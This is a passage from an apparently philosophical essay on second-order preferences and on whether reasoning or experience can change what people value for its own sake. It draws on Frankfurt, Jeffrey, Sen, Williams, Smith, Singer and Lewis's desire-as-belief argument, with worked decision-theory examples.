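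Lewis's condition of imaginative acquaintance helps more. Later in the novel Huck writes a letter to Jim's owner, but before sending it he remembers Jim taking extra watches so that Huck could sleep. This vivid memory leads him to tear up the letter and protect Jim again, though he still believes he is doing wrong and expects to go to hell for it. Perhaps if he had also fully imagined what slavery would be like for Jim, he would have stopped wishing that he wanted to send the letter. It is an open question whether everyone who imagined it would respond the same way.

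Huck's higher desire can also be explained without treating it as basic. *Wanting to Want*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes Larry, who has grown up believing that homosexuality is wrong and desperately wants not to be attracted to his neighbour. One suggestion there is that Larry's real second-order desire is to do the right thing, and that he is mistaken about what that is. Similarly, Huck may want to be rid of his sympathy only because he believes it leads him into theft. If so, his second-order desire is derived, and correcting his moral belief would remove that desire without changing any of his terminal values.

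This is probably the best account of Huck and Larry, but it won't cover every case. A young man might admire ruthlessness and want to stop pitying people just because he wants to be hard, not because he thinks pity is immoral or bad for his career. He may have no false belief whose correction would make him give up this wish.

### What such desires do to values

Second-order desires can explain the direction of some changes in value. Suppose two people crave cigarettes equally, but only one wants to lose the craving. She goes to a clinic, avoids her friends who smoke, and keeps trying through several relapses. If the craving eventually disappears, her second-order desire explains both her effort and its aim. The outgoing man who lost his taste for company after a bereavement had no such desire guiding the change. Frankfurt (2005), in his Tanner Lectures, connected this kind of self-reform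 with people's ability to observe their own minds as if from a distance. Someone who notices what he feels can approve or disapprove of it, and can want to stay as he is or to be different.

She may want to lose the craving only because she wants to live longer. In that case a derived second-order desire leads her to get rid of something she wanted for its own sake. A second-order desire can also protect a value. The willing addict would revive a fading craving, and the priest might put his books away and go back to daily prayer.

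Wanting to change one's desires is not enough to change them. Velleman, whose argument Peeters recounts, discussed Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought the man became ill because he tried to cut himself off from his hatred, not because his feelings were mixed. Frankfurt answered that a person can reject a desire without pushing it out of consciousness. That may be true, but someone who consciously rejects a desire may still have it. People mostly have to work on their desires indirectly, through habits and surroundings. Watson compared cultivating an appetite to jumping from an airplane, since the new desire may persist whether or not the person still approves of it.

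People don't always try to change what they disapprove of in themselves, either. Killmister describes Sally, who knows that her fear of flying is irrational but may regard it as an important part of who she is. If so, she takes the fear as a good reason to drive, and she might be sorry to lose it.

None of this settles which desire should yield when a higher-order desire conflicts with a lower-order one. Most of us side with the higher desire in the unwilling addict's case and the lower one in Huck's. The two cases have the same structure, so something other than order must make the difference. If a higher desire rests on a belief, we can ask whether the belief is true. For example, if the priest wants to keep wanting to serve God only because he is afraid of losing his home, the offer of a pension might end the conflict. But he may want to keep that desire for its own sake, even as it fades.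 In that case, the fact that one desire is about the other gives him no reason to favour either.

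## Preferences among preferences in decision theory

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey tried to formalize this kind of conflict in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), which describes a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of such a case.

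Many theories of choice cannot express a preference about another preference. A theory that ranks baskets of goods can include cigarettes and bread, but not a preference for cigarettes, because a preference is not a good. Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes its basis as a large algebra of propositions, each with a probability. "She smokes" is a proposition, and so is "she prefers smoking to abstaining". Both belong to the algebra, so the theory can represent her preferences about both.

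To write this down, Jeffrey introduced a connective, Pref, which joins two sentences to form a third. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that it belongs to the same grammatical category as the logician's symbol for strict implication. If S stands for "she smokes" and A for "she abstains", the smoker's condition is:

S Pref A

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

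These lines are consistent because they compare different pairs of propositions. She would contradict herself only if she preferred smoking to abstaining and also abstaining to smoking. The second line is itself a proposition, so she could have a third-order preference about it, and so on. In *A logic of higher-order preferences*, Jiang and Naumov (2024) give a complete and decidable logic for a related notion, in which an agent prefers agents with one kind of preferences to other agents.

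Jeffrey's theory also has a desirability function, which measures how welcome the news would be that a proposition is true. To find a proposition's desirability, we take each way it could be true, multiply that way's desirability by its probability given the proposition, and add up the results. So we can calculate how glad the smoker would be to learn that she prefers abstaining.

### Sen's rankings of rankings

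The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar idea by criticizing economists for giving each person one preference ordering and expecting it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he wrote that someone with no use for distinctions among these "must be a bit of a fool".

*Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. You feel sympathy when another person's suffering makes you feel worse, and you act from commitment when you choose something you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative.

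Suppose a woman has a free Saturday. She could go to the beach, help her brother move house, or canvass for a cause she believes in but finds tedious to promote. At least three orderings describe her:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, ignoring sympathy | beach | brother | canvassing |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | brother | beach | canvassing |
| Her actual choices | canvassing | brother | beach |

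Sen proposed that we rank preference orderings as well as options. Suppose a woman can canvass, help her brother or go to the beach, and she chooses to canvass. Her morality might put the ordering behind her actual choices first, the one that includes sympathy for her brother second, and the one that ignores it last. We learn more from this ranking than which ordering is most moral. If she stopped canvassing and helped her brother, she could still say she was doing better than someone who cared only about the beach. The ranking may also be incomplete. Three options allow six strict orderings, and she need not have a view about the other three.

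The ranking doesn't have to be moral. Sen mentioned people who wish they liked vegetarian food more, or enjoyed smoking less. He also pointed out that choices reveal at most one of a person's orderings, and we have to learn about the rest from introspection and conversation. An economist who watched Jeffrey's smoker buy cigarettes every day would learn nothing about her wish to prefer abstaining.

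*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reports Sen's criticism that John Harsanyi gave each person an ethical ordering and a subjective one but no basis for choosing between them. Sen's meta-ranking can put one above the other, but when the two conflict, a person still needs a further principle to get from "this ordering is better" to "act on it now". Sen said he was offering a structure within which people could formulate different theories.

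### Whether she must prefer the preferences she has

Alejandro Pérez Carballo objected to Jeffrey's model in "Rationality & Second-Order Preferences" (2018). He argued that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, Jeffrey's two lines cannot both be true of a rational smoker. He granted that it seems natural to say that unwilling addicts don't endorse their preferences, but denied that a preference for other preferences is the right way to model this.

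A simple calculation makes the conclusion plausible, though it is not his proof. Suppose the smoker values smoking at 10 and abstaining at 6, and acts on whichever preference she has nine times in ten. If she prefers smoking, her expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. If she prefers abstaining, it is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. A preference for smoking makes her more likely to get what she values more, so she prefers to have that preference.

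The exact numbers matter little. If she acts on her preference with probability p, the gap between the two totals is (2p − 1) × (10 − 6), which is positive when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.5 her preferences have no effect on what she does, so she is indifferent between them. Similar reasoning lies behind the argument that rational agents would protect their goals from change.

Ji recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Sören Halldén that supports the same conclusion. A man is about to have brain surgery that will leave him unable to distinguish either water from gasoline or orange juice from grape juice, and he can choose which preference to keep. He will obviously keep his preference for water over gasoline, because losing it could be far worse for him by his present standards.

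The calculation assumes that a preference matters only through the acts it leads to, which is often false. Some people will cooperate only with those who want to cooperate, so a selfish person might benefit from wanting to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by being selfish, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Sen also suggested that people in this situation might ask which preferences it would be good to have.

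Suppose the smoker values being a person who prefers abstinence, whether or not she abstains. If this adds 4 to the value of preferring abstinence, the total is 6.4 + 4 = 10.4, which is more than the 9.6 for preferring smoking. Jeffrey's pattern returns whenever the added value is more than 3.2.

In Jeffrey's theory the bonus can also be too large. Skyrms notes that Jeffrey designed his system for cases in which states of the world are not independent of acts, and that he wanted to avoid causal notions. An act can therefore be desirable because of what it indicates. Suppose the smoker thinks she is equally likely to have either preference. If she abstains, it is 90% likely that she prefers abstaining, and if she smokes, it is 10% likely. With a bonus of 6, abstaining is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 and smoking 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.6. She now prefers to abstain because it would be such good news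 about her character, so her conflict disappears. Given these beliefs, Jeffrey's pattern requires a bonus between 3.2 and 5. If she is already sure that she prefers smoking, the bonus has no upper limit, because abstaining gives her no evidence about her preference.

### What the bonus leaves out

The bonus has some merit as an account of the addict's conflict, because many smokers care what kind of people they are, and a decision theorist can reasonably treat this as one more thing they care about.

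But the bonus could have any source. An uncle might promise the smoker a legacy if she comes to prefer abstinence, even if she goes on smoking. Or she might think that abstaining would be easy without the craving. If abstaining without a craving would be worth 10 to her, then preferring abstinence is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, again more than 9.6. She would have Jeffrey's pattern in both cases, but she need not find anything wrong with wanting to smoke, since she could be motivated by the legacy or by an easier time abstaining.

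Even when the bonus does come from her ideals, she still values smoking at 10, however large the bonus is. She also values having a certain character, much as she might want to be taller. But the unwilling addict usually complains that smoking is not worth 10 and that she is wrong to want it so much.

We can represent her complaint with a second valuation of the same two acts. Suppose that on reflection she would put smoking at 2 and abstaining at 8. Preferring smoking is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, and preferring abstinence 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. By this valuation, it is better for her to prefer abstinence by a margin of 4.8, without any bonus for character. The first valuation explains why she smokes, and the second why she wishes she didn't want to. By either valuation alone, it is still better to prefer the act ranked higher, so this doesn't refute Pérez Carballo's conclusion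 about an agent with a single ranking.

Adding the two valuations together removes the conflict between them. Smoking then comes to 12 and abstaining to 14, and preferring abstinence comes out ahead of preferring smoking by 13.8 to 12.2. These are the values of a woman who prefers to abstain and is glad that she does, so the sum doesn't explain why she is still smoking.

The psychological account in *second order preferences* also compares first-order and second-order preferences on one scale. It treats first-order preferences as reflexes, including acquired ones such as a workaholic's urge to work, and second-order preferences as products of reflection. On this account, when the two conflict, a person should act on whichever would yield more utility. This could be sensible advice, but a smoker who follows it has to decide how much weight to give her desire to smoke against her criticism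 of that desire, and she may think the desire deserves none.

### Pride, guilt and the options on offer

Ji keeps the two valuations separate by looking at what a person chooses from. In his model, an act of choosing has a value of its own, which depends on how the chosen option compares with a reference option on the same menu. The comparison uses the person's ideal preference, which may differ from her preference over outcomes. In simplified form:

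value of choosing x from a menu = u(x) + v(x) − v(r)

Here, u is how much she likes the outcome, v is how highly it ranks by her ideal, and r is the reference option. For some people, r is the most ideal option available, so they can feel guilt for falling short of it but no pride in choosing it.

Suppose the smoker's u is 10 for smoking and 6 for abstaining, and her v is 0 for smoking and 3 for abstaining. If she can do either, smoking is worth 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 and abstaining is worth 6 + 3 − 3 = 6, so she smokes and feels guilty. If smoking were her only option, r would be smoking, and smoking would be worth 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. She would therefore be happiest with no choice but to smoke.

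An observer could in principle detect guilt of this kind by changing the menu. If the menu never changes, v(r) is constant, and Ji shows that behaviour then cannot distinguish a second-order preference from a first-order one. He considers this a serious limitation of earlier work, including Jeffrey's, in which the smoker always faces the same two options.

Ji's model is about a different wish from Jeffrey's, though. Ji uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one had that preference. He contrasts this with wanting to be in a certain state of mind. His example is a killer who has decided not to kill but may still want to be rid of the desire. Likewise, an unwilling addict who got through the evening without the drug could have nothing to feel guilty about and still hate her craving.

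### Kara and the reflective judgement

A second valuation also needs some claim to authority. Without one, as Watson objected to Frankfurt, it is just one more competing valuation. In "Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality" (2011), Donald Bruckner rejected the view that second-order preferences trump first-order ones, a possibility Alfred Mele had raised. He also rejected the weaker view that they give extra force to the first-order preferences they favour.

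One of his examples is Kara, who has a second-order preference to prefer spending now to saving now. If she in fact prefers to save, the trumping view implies that she ought to spend, but this seems wrong. She may have picked up this second-order preference from an evening with extravagant friends, and it would be odd for it to overrule her actual preference just because it is about that preference.

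One might reply that Kara doesn't really prefer to prefer spending, all things considered. Bruckner agreed that her wish carries little weight, but for a different reason. He distinguished a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective evaluative judgement about a first-order preference, and held that only the judgement has the authority people tend to attribute to second-order preferences in general.

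The two can even conflict. Bruckner cites A. C. W. Bethel's case of a man who wants a Porsche and wants to be rid of that desire. The man might conclude that he ought to get rid of the second desire instead, because it is spoiling his fun.

On Bruckner's account, mere second-order preferences still bear on actions that would change or maintain a first-order preference, and they belong in the same ranking as everything else the agent cares about. Suppose the smoker's bonus for preferring abstinence is 5, so that having this preference is worth 11.4 to her, or 1.8 more than her present one. A clinic offers a treatment whose unpleasantness counts as a loss of 1. If it has an 80% chance of changing her preference, the expected gain is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, and she should go. At 50% the expected gain is only 0.9, so she should stay at home. Neither result gives her a reason to refuse tonight's cigarette,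 unless smoking it would strengthen the preference she wants to lose.

This account works well for Kara's wish and for the smoker who wants her uncle's money. It is less complete for the smoker who judges that cigarettes are not worth what she gives up for them. Her judgement counts against smoking tonight whether or not abstaining would change her preferences. It may also be about smoking itself rather than her desire to smoke, as Watson thought such judgements usually are.

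To represent self-criticism, a model has to include both a person's second ranking and what that ranking is based on. Kara's wish and the smoker's judgement could produce identical rankings of preferences. But the rankings would differ if Kara stopped seeing her extravagant friends and forgot about spending, or if the smoker learned that cigarettes were harmless and free and no longer objected to wanting them.

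## Whether argument can change what someone wants for its own sake

Suppose a friend argues the smoker into judging that cigarettes are not worth what she gives up for them. Her desire to smoke might be just as strong afterwards. Whether argument could weaken the desire itself, or give her a new one, is a question that David Hume made famous in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The argument that philosophers usually take from him has two premises:

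1. Reasoning produces only beliefs.
2. A belief can neither move a person to act nor give her a new desire unless it combines with a desire she already has.

It follows that reasoning can change what someone wants only by way of something else she wants. If she wants to go to Vienna, you can argue her into wanting a ticket for the night train by showing her the timetable. If she wants to go only to hear an orchestra, you might argue her out of going by pointing out that it is away on tour. But if she wants something for its own sake, that desire doesn't depend on another one that you could appeal to.

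A Humean can agree that arguments sometimes cause changes in terminal values. A student might lose his love of poetry after a year of seminars about it. The Humean denies only that reasoning ever supports such a change the way premises support a conclusion.

Smith (1988) showed in *Reason and Desire* that the first premise needs correcting. Hume thought that when we call a desire unreasonable, we are really criticizing a belief behind it. For example, a man may want to drink what is in his glass because he doesn't know that the gin in it is mixed with petrol. But a woman might want to buy a Picasso, believe that the painting in front of her is one, and still not want to buy it, though nothing else she wants counts against buying it. She may have no false beliefs, and she may draw every conclusion that follows from the beliefs she has. Her mistake is that she hasn't formed the desire to buy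 this painting. So there are standards for reasoning from desires and beliefs to new desires, as well as from beliefs to other beliefs.

This is a good argument, but it does little to weaken Hume's conclusion, because the desire she ought to form derives from her desire for a Picasso. A Humean can amend the premise to say that reasoning produces only beliefs and derived desires.

### How much deliberation can include

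The best-known modern defence of a broadly Humean view leaves a surprisingly large role for reasoning. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams (1981) argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to want to do it by deliberating from her "subjective motivational set". This set includes her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways.

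Williams thinks deliberation includes much more than finding means to an end. It includes choosing the most convenient or pleasant way to satisfy a desire, arranging one's time to satisfy several, and deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more. It also includes working out what would count as getting what one wants, such as what would make for an entertaining evening. The priest would be deliberating in this last way if he asked himself what a life given to something greater than himself would involve.

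Williams also counted imagination as part of deliberation. Suppose a woman has always wanted to live on a remote island for its own sake, not for her health or to write a book. A friend who spent six winters on one tells her about it in detail. She already knew that the winters were dark and that storms stopped the ferry, but she had never pictured the fourth day of a storm with nobody new to talk to. Now that she pictures it, she no longer wants to live there. Williams thought imagination could create desires in the same way.

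If her desire for the island did not depend on any other desire, she has lost a terminal value by a process that Williams counted as rational. He could therefore accept that argument sometimes changes terminal values, but he rejected the idea that a person could have a reason to do something regardless of what was in her motivational set.

His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army too. He hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation starting from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to do so.

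Williams replied that if something is a reason for acting, it must be possible for someone to act for that reason. Owen could do so if he came to believe that his family's tradition was a reason to enlist. A rousing speech might bring him to believe this, but his family would need to show that he could reach the belief by reasoning correctly. He could do that only by starting from something he already cared about, and then the reason would depend on his motivational set after all. Williams concluded that the family could call Owen selfish, or say that things would be better if he enlisted, but that calling him irrational would be a bluff.

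This is persuasive if reasoning about what to do must always start from a motive, which is roughly what Williams's opponents deny. It also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose Owen spends a week reading his grandfather's letters from a siege and finds that he wants to be a soldier. He may have deliberated from his love for his grandfather, or the letters may have converted him without deliberation. Williams said that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. This didn't trouble him, because he wasn't trying to prove anyone irrational. But without fixed boundaries, there will sometimes be no definite answer to whether an argument changed someone's values by reasoning or in some other way.

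### Whether a belief could produce a desire

Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism* that Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, separated two doubts. Content scepticism is the doubt that reason gives any substantive guidance about what to choose. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason can move us to follow such guidance. Korsgaard argued, against Hume and Williams, that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism and so can't be used to support it.

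Suppose that reason requires us to help people in need. Then someone who believes that a stranger needs her help will want to help, insofar as she is rational. If she doesn't want to help, we can't conclude that there is no such requirement, because she may not be fully rational. Korsgaard said that rage, grief, depression and illness can stop people from responding to reasons. They can also stop people from drawing an obvious conclusion from their beliefs, and nobody takes this to show that logic is powerless.

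Korsgaard's reply makes it harder to draw conclusions about what reason requires from facts about motivation. She needs a separate argument to show that reason requires us to help anyone.

Smith thought Korsgaard was wrong to say that beliefs could be motives, because a motive involves having a goal. If the world doesn't match your goal, you have a reason to change the world, whereas if it doesn't match your belief, you should change the belief. But Smith pointed out that a belief could still rationally give rise to a desire without being a motive for it. If you believe that it is Sunday and that the shops close on Sundays, you conclude that the shops are closed. Your two beliefs explain your conclusion, but they weren't your motives for drawing it.

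This matters because Hume's second premise combines two claims. The first is that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire, and the second is that a belief can't produce a new desire without an old one. The first is plausible, and people often accept the second because of it. But if Smith is right, beliefs might produce desires that move us to act.

Everyday examples don't settle whether a belief can produce a desire by itself. In a case that Smith takes from Thomas Nagel, you realize that your heel is on a man's gouty toe and you want to move it. Perhaps the belief that you are hurting him produced this desire by itself. Or perhaps you already wanted not to hurt people, and only needed the belief to know how to avoid it. Smith thought the way we ordinarily explain desires was too unsystematic to favour either description. He added that someone who thinks reason requires us to care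 about others could accept the second description and say that every fully rational person wants not to hurt people.

### Making desires more coherent

In a later paper, "Internal Reasons" (1995), Smith proposed a way for reasoning to produce terminal values. In a review, Overton (1996) quotes the paper's central claim: "Systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old."

Suppose a woman wants to visit her aunt in hospital, write to a friend in prison, and sit with a neighbour whose wife has just died. She notices that these desires would all make sense if she also had a more general one, that nobody she knows should be alone when in trouble. The general desire would unify and help to justify the desires she already has, without being a means to visiting her aunt. If she adopts it, it may conflict with another desire, such as her wish to avoid her brother until his divorce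 is over. According to Smith, a more coherent and unified set of desires is rationally preferable, so reasoning could support both adopting the general desire and giving up the wish to avoid her brother.

Overton objected that reason does not require a change just because it would make someone's desires more unified, since many other changes might unify them equally well. The woman could, for example, stop wanting to write to her friend in prison and decide that what she cares about is family and neighbours. Overton also saw no reason why everyone should systematize all their desires. Someone who likes chess, old maps and swimming in cold water has not made a mistake if nothing connects these interests.

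Smith had hoped to limit this freedom by arguing that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he admits that this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each try to make their moral views coherent and consider each other's premises carefully. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, and Shcanlon comes to believe in a morality based on principles that people could agree to. We would already have to know what is worth wanting to say that one of them started from bad premises. Smith now looks for an answer in what it is to be an agent.

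He still thinks coherence puts rational pressure on at least some intrinsic desires, and this seems right. The woman's general concern for people in trouble is neither a means to something else nor an accident. But many different sets of desires are coherent, so two people who reason equally well may still want different things for their own sake.

### The child in the pond

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a famous argument of this kind in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). If you walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning in it, you ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though you would get your clothes muddy. Singer used this example to support a general argument:

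1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving money to relief organizations, we can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.

Singer concluded that we ought to give. His example of a child drowning in a pond appeals to a value that nearly everyone already holds, since almost anyone would care much more about the child's life than about their own clothes. The second premise extends that concern to everyone we could help. He held that it makes no moral difference how far away they are or how many other people could help them.

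A passer-by might wade in without hesitating but never have given anything to charity. How the argument could change him depends on what he already wanted. Perhaps he wanted children everywhere to live but thought that charities wasted the money. In that case he learns something about means from the third premise, and his new desire to donate is a derived one. Or perhaps he cared about suffering in a vague way and had never asked himself whose. The argument may then lead him to specify an end he already had.

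In the most difficult case, he wants, for its own sake, to rescue people he comes across, and has no such concern for anyone else. He can't derive a desire to save distant children from this desire and the facts, so the second premise would require him to start caring about something new. Experimenters can measure whether people give more after reading Singer's argument, but a larger donation would fit any of these three descriptions.

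The passer-by might reject the extension by saying that he only cares about people who are nearby. But suppose he sees a live video of a child trapped in a flooding cellar in another country, and he can drain the cellar by pressing a button. If he would press it, distance isn't what matters to him.

He might then say he would press it because nobody else could. But if he would still go into the pond with ten other people standing around it doing nothing, this isn't the difference either.

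He has a better answer if he points out that rescuing the child from the pond takes an afternoon and ruins a pair of trousers, whereas there will always be more children he could save by donating. This position is consistent, but it is a reason to limit how much he gives rather than to give nothing.

Finally, he could say that he wants to save only people he can see. If he would turn away from the cellar once the screen went dark, and would admit that strangers could treat his own children the same way, he is consistent. We might think he is callous, but it is hard to find a mistake in his reasoning unless we can show that reason requires him to care about people he can't see.

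He could also become consistent by agreeing that the two children are alike and no longer caring about the one in the pond. Hardly anyone does this, because most people are more confident that they should save the child than that they may keep their money. But consistency alone doesn't determine which attitude he should give up.

### Why reasoning adds more easily than it removes

A further problem may be that reasoning can't make someone give up an attitude at all. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2019) formalizes the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning, which applies to intentions and preferences as well as beliefs. It represents a person's mind as a set of attitudes. A person who follows a rule of reasoning adds a certain attitude if she already has certain others. For example, if she intends to swim and believes she must undress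 to do so, a rule may lead her to intend to undress.

These rules can't remove attitudes, and they can't respond to the absence of one. Broome thought that conscious reasoning always moves from some attitudes to another attitude. Dietrich and colleagues then ask which requirements of rationality a person could come to satisfy by reasoning, whatever attitudes she starts with. The answer depends on the type of requirement:

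| Type | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | Yes |
| Consistency | You do not prefer A to B and also B to A | No |
| Completeness | You prefer A to B, prefer B to A, or are indifferent | Not without risking inconsistency |

Closedness requirements have the same structure as the rules, because they require someone with certain attitudes to have a further one. Someone who violates a consistency requirement has too many attitudes, so adding more won't fix the violation.

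Completeness is less obvious. Suppose the priest prefers the field hospital to a parish and a parish to the monastery, but has formed no preference between the hospital and the monastery. If he filled that gap with a rule that always favours the monastery, his preferences would run in a circle, because he would prefer the hospital to the parish, the parish to the monastery and the monastery to the hospital. Any rule that fills gaps regardless of his other preferences can produce such a circle.

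So on this model, reasoning alone could never rid the priest of his desire to serve God. He could conclude that he ought not to have it, but this would give him a new belief and leave the desire unchanged.

Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning could still remove an attitude indirectly. It might take away a person's grounds for the attitude, which would then disappear by itself. It might produce a conflicting attitude, so that the old one fades instead of being renewed. Or an attitude formed consciously might crowd out an unconscious one. The loss of grounds fits derived preferences best, since a terminal value doesn't rest on other preferences. A terminal value would more likely fade or be crowded out, and the last step would then be automatic rather than reasoned.

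The consistency result depends on the view that reasoning can't end in the absence of an attitude, and the completeness result depends on the view that it can't start from such an absence. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that both difficulties disappear if we reject both views. Someone who says "I no longer have any reason to want this, so I'm letting it go" seems to be reasoning, and it is not obvious that he must be describing two separate processes.

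The positive result is more relevant to Hume. It holds for any theory of rationality, including one that requires people to want whatever they believe to be good. If that theory were correct, a set of rules would take people from the belief to the desire without making a consistent mind inconsistent. We can't tell from the model whether the theory is correct, so Korsgaard's question about what reason requires remains open.

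### Desire as belief

David Lewis thought he could rule out one theory of this kind mathematically. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1988) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is pleasant and an old friend of yours, while Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be best. An opponent of Hume might say that your belief moved you to act against all your desires. A Humean would answer that you also wanted to do what was good, and that this desire was stronger than your liking for Neiss.

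Lewis considered the view that to desire something just is to believe that it is good, or at least that the two always go together in a rational person. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let G be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. Write C for your credence, which is how likely you think something is, and V for how desirable you find it. In simplified form, Lewis's argument goes as follows:

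1. The desirability of A equals your credence that A is good: V(A) = C(G).
2. This must still hold after you learn that A is true. Your credence in G will then be what it previously was on the supposition that A is true, so V(A) after learning A = C(G given A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is: V(A) after learning A = V(A).
4. Therefore, C(G given A) = C(G). In other words, learning A can't affect your credence that A is good.
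5. This must remain true whatever else you learn. But if you learn that A and G are not both true, then C(G given A) falls to zero while C(G) does not.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Meane will get the job and a 60% chance that this would be good, and you treat the two questions as independent. Then there is a 30% chance that Meane gets the job and it is good, a 20% chance that Meane gets it and it isn't good, a 30% chance that Meane doesn't get it but it would have been good, and a 20% chance that Meane doesn't get it and it wouldn't have been good.

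A well-informed colleague now tells you that Meane's appointment won't both happen and be good. This rules out the first possibility and leaves the other three, which had a total probability of 70%. Your credence that the appointment would be good is now 30/70, or about 43%, so by step 1 its desirability is 0.43. But if you learned that Meane had got the job, you would be certain that the appointment wasn't good, and its desirability would drop to zero. This contradicts step 3.

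Step 3 is called Invariance. The argument for it is that Jeffrey's formula for desirability already weights each way A could be true by its probability given A, and learning A doesn't change those weights.

Huw Price responded in "Defending Desire-as-Belief" (1989) by replacing the equation in step 1. He proposed that the desirability of A should equal your credence that A is good on the supposition that A is true, or C(G given A). Learning A can't change this number, so Invariance holds automatically. Price's version also gives a more sensible result in the example. Once your colleague has spoken, you know that if Meane gets the job, it won't be a good thing, so the appointment should have no appeal for you. Price's formula immediately gives it a desirability of zero, whereas the original formula still gives 0.43.

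Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defended a related thesis, that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. He showed that it is consistent with decision theory, and thought that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. If they should, the thesis leaves open whether beliefs about goodness produce desires or only match them. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

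Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the equation in step 1 for a limited range of propositions and question the later steps. They divide each possible world into plain facts and facts about what is good, and suppose that a person's credences about the two are independent. Learning a plain fact, such as who got the job, then never changes her credences about what is good. The colleague's remark was not a plain fact, because it linked who got the job to whether the appointment was good. If we consider only updates on plain facts, the contradiction in step 5 never arises.

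People often do think that facts and values are linked. If you trust the hiring committee, learning that it chose Meane is some evidence that Meane was a good choice. In such cases, Bradley and List would drop Invariance instead. When learning that A is true gives you evidence about whether A is good, you would expect it to change how much you want A too.

Another problem with Invariance is that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using, as Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) show in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. In that theory, desirability measures how welcome something would be as news, and something you already know is no longer news. But giving up Invariance doesn't save the simplest version of desire as belief, because Stefánsson and Bradley also refute, without assuming Invariance, every version with only two levels of goodness.

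Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, found a different gap in Lewis's argument. The reference of "good" may depend partly on a person's state of mind, much as the reference of "here" depends on where she is. If so, G may be a different proposition before and after she learns A, and Lewis can't combine the equations in steps 1 and 2.

Lewis's proof therefore rules out only a simple equation between desire and belief. It leaves open the broader idea that rational people's desires follow their beliefs about what is good. That idea still needs independent support, and its defenders have to agree with Smith that people in despair who see the good in something without wanting it are irrational.

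### What argument could do to the passer-by

The passer-by who wants only to rescue people he comes across is a good test of these views. On a strictly Humean view, we could tell him everything about malaria and the price of bed nets without giving him any reason to care about distant children. Hearing about them might still cause him to care, just as the letter ended a man's taste for parties, but not by giving him a reason.

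Williams would also allow that deliberation can give someone a new desire. We could describe a particular child in a particular village until the passer-by imagined her as clearly as the child in the pond. If he then wanted her to live, he would have reached that desire by deliberating from the sympathy he already had. But if he imagined her clearly and felt nothing, Williams would not call him irrational.

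On Smith's view, if a man would rescue a friend's child, a stranger's child or an enemy's child, we could argue that he has a reason to adopt a general concern for children, because it would make sense of his willingness to rescue each of them. He could answer that a concern for whoever is in front of him makes sense of it equally well.

If desires follow beliefs about what is good, convincing someone that saving distant children is good would be enough to make him want it, insofar as he is rational. In Bradley and List's model with independent credences, plain facts such as the price of bed nets could not change his mind about whether it is good, but an argument that distance doesn't matter might. Convincing him could still be difficult, as Singer and Scanlon found when they tried to convince each other.

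Korsgaard's reply leaves open a stronger possibility, that he would be irrational not to care about distant children, whatever he cares about now. But none of the arguments above shows that reason requires him to care about them. There is a much better case that argument can sometimes change terminal values, since even Williams allowed that a person could gain or lose a desire by imagining its object properly. But such changes start from something the person already cares about, and people who care about different things at the start may not end up wanting the same things.

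## How experience changes values, and how to choose beforehand

An argument about what to value has to start from something a person already cares about, but experience may not have to. Some people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child become devoted once the child arrives. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives emigration as another example, since people's values tend to shift toward those of the society they move to. People can often foresee such changes and then have to decide whether to go ahead.

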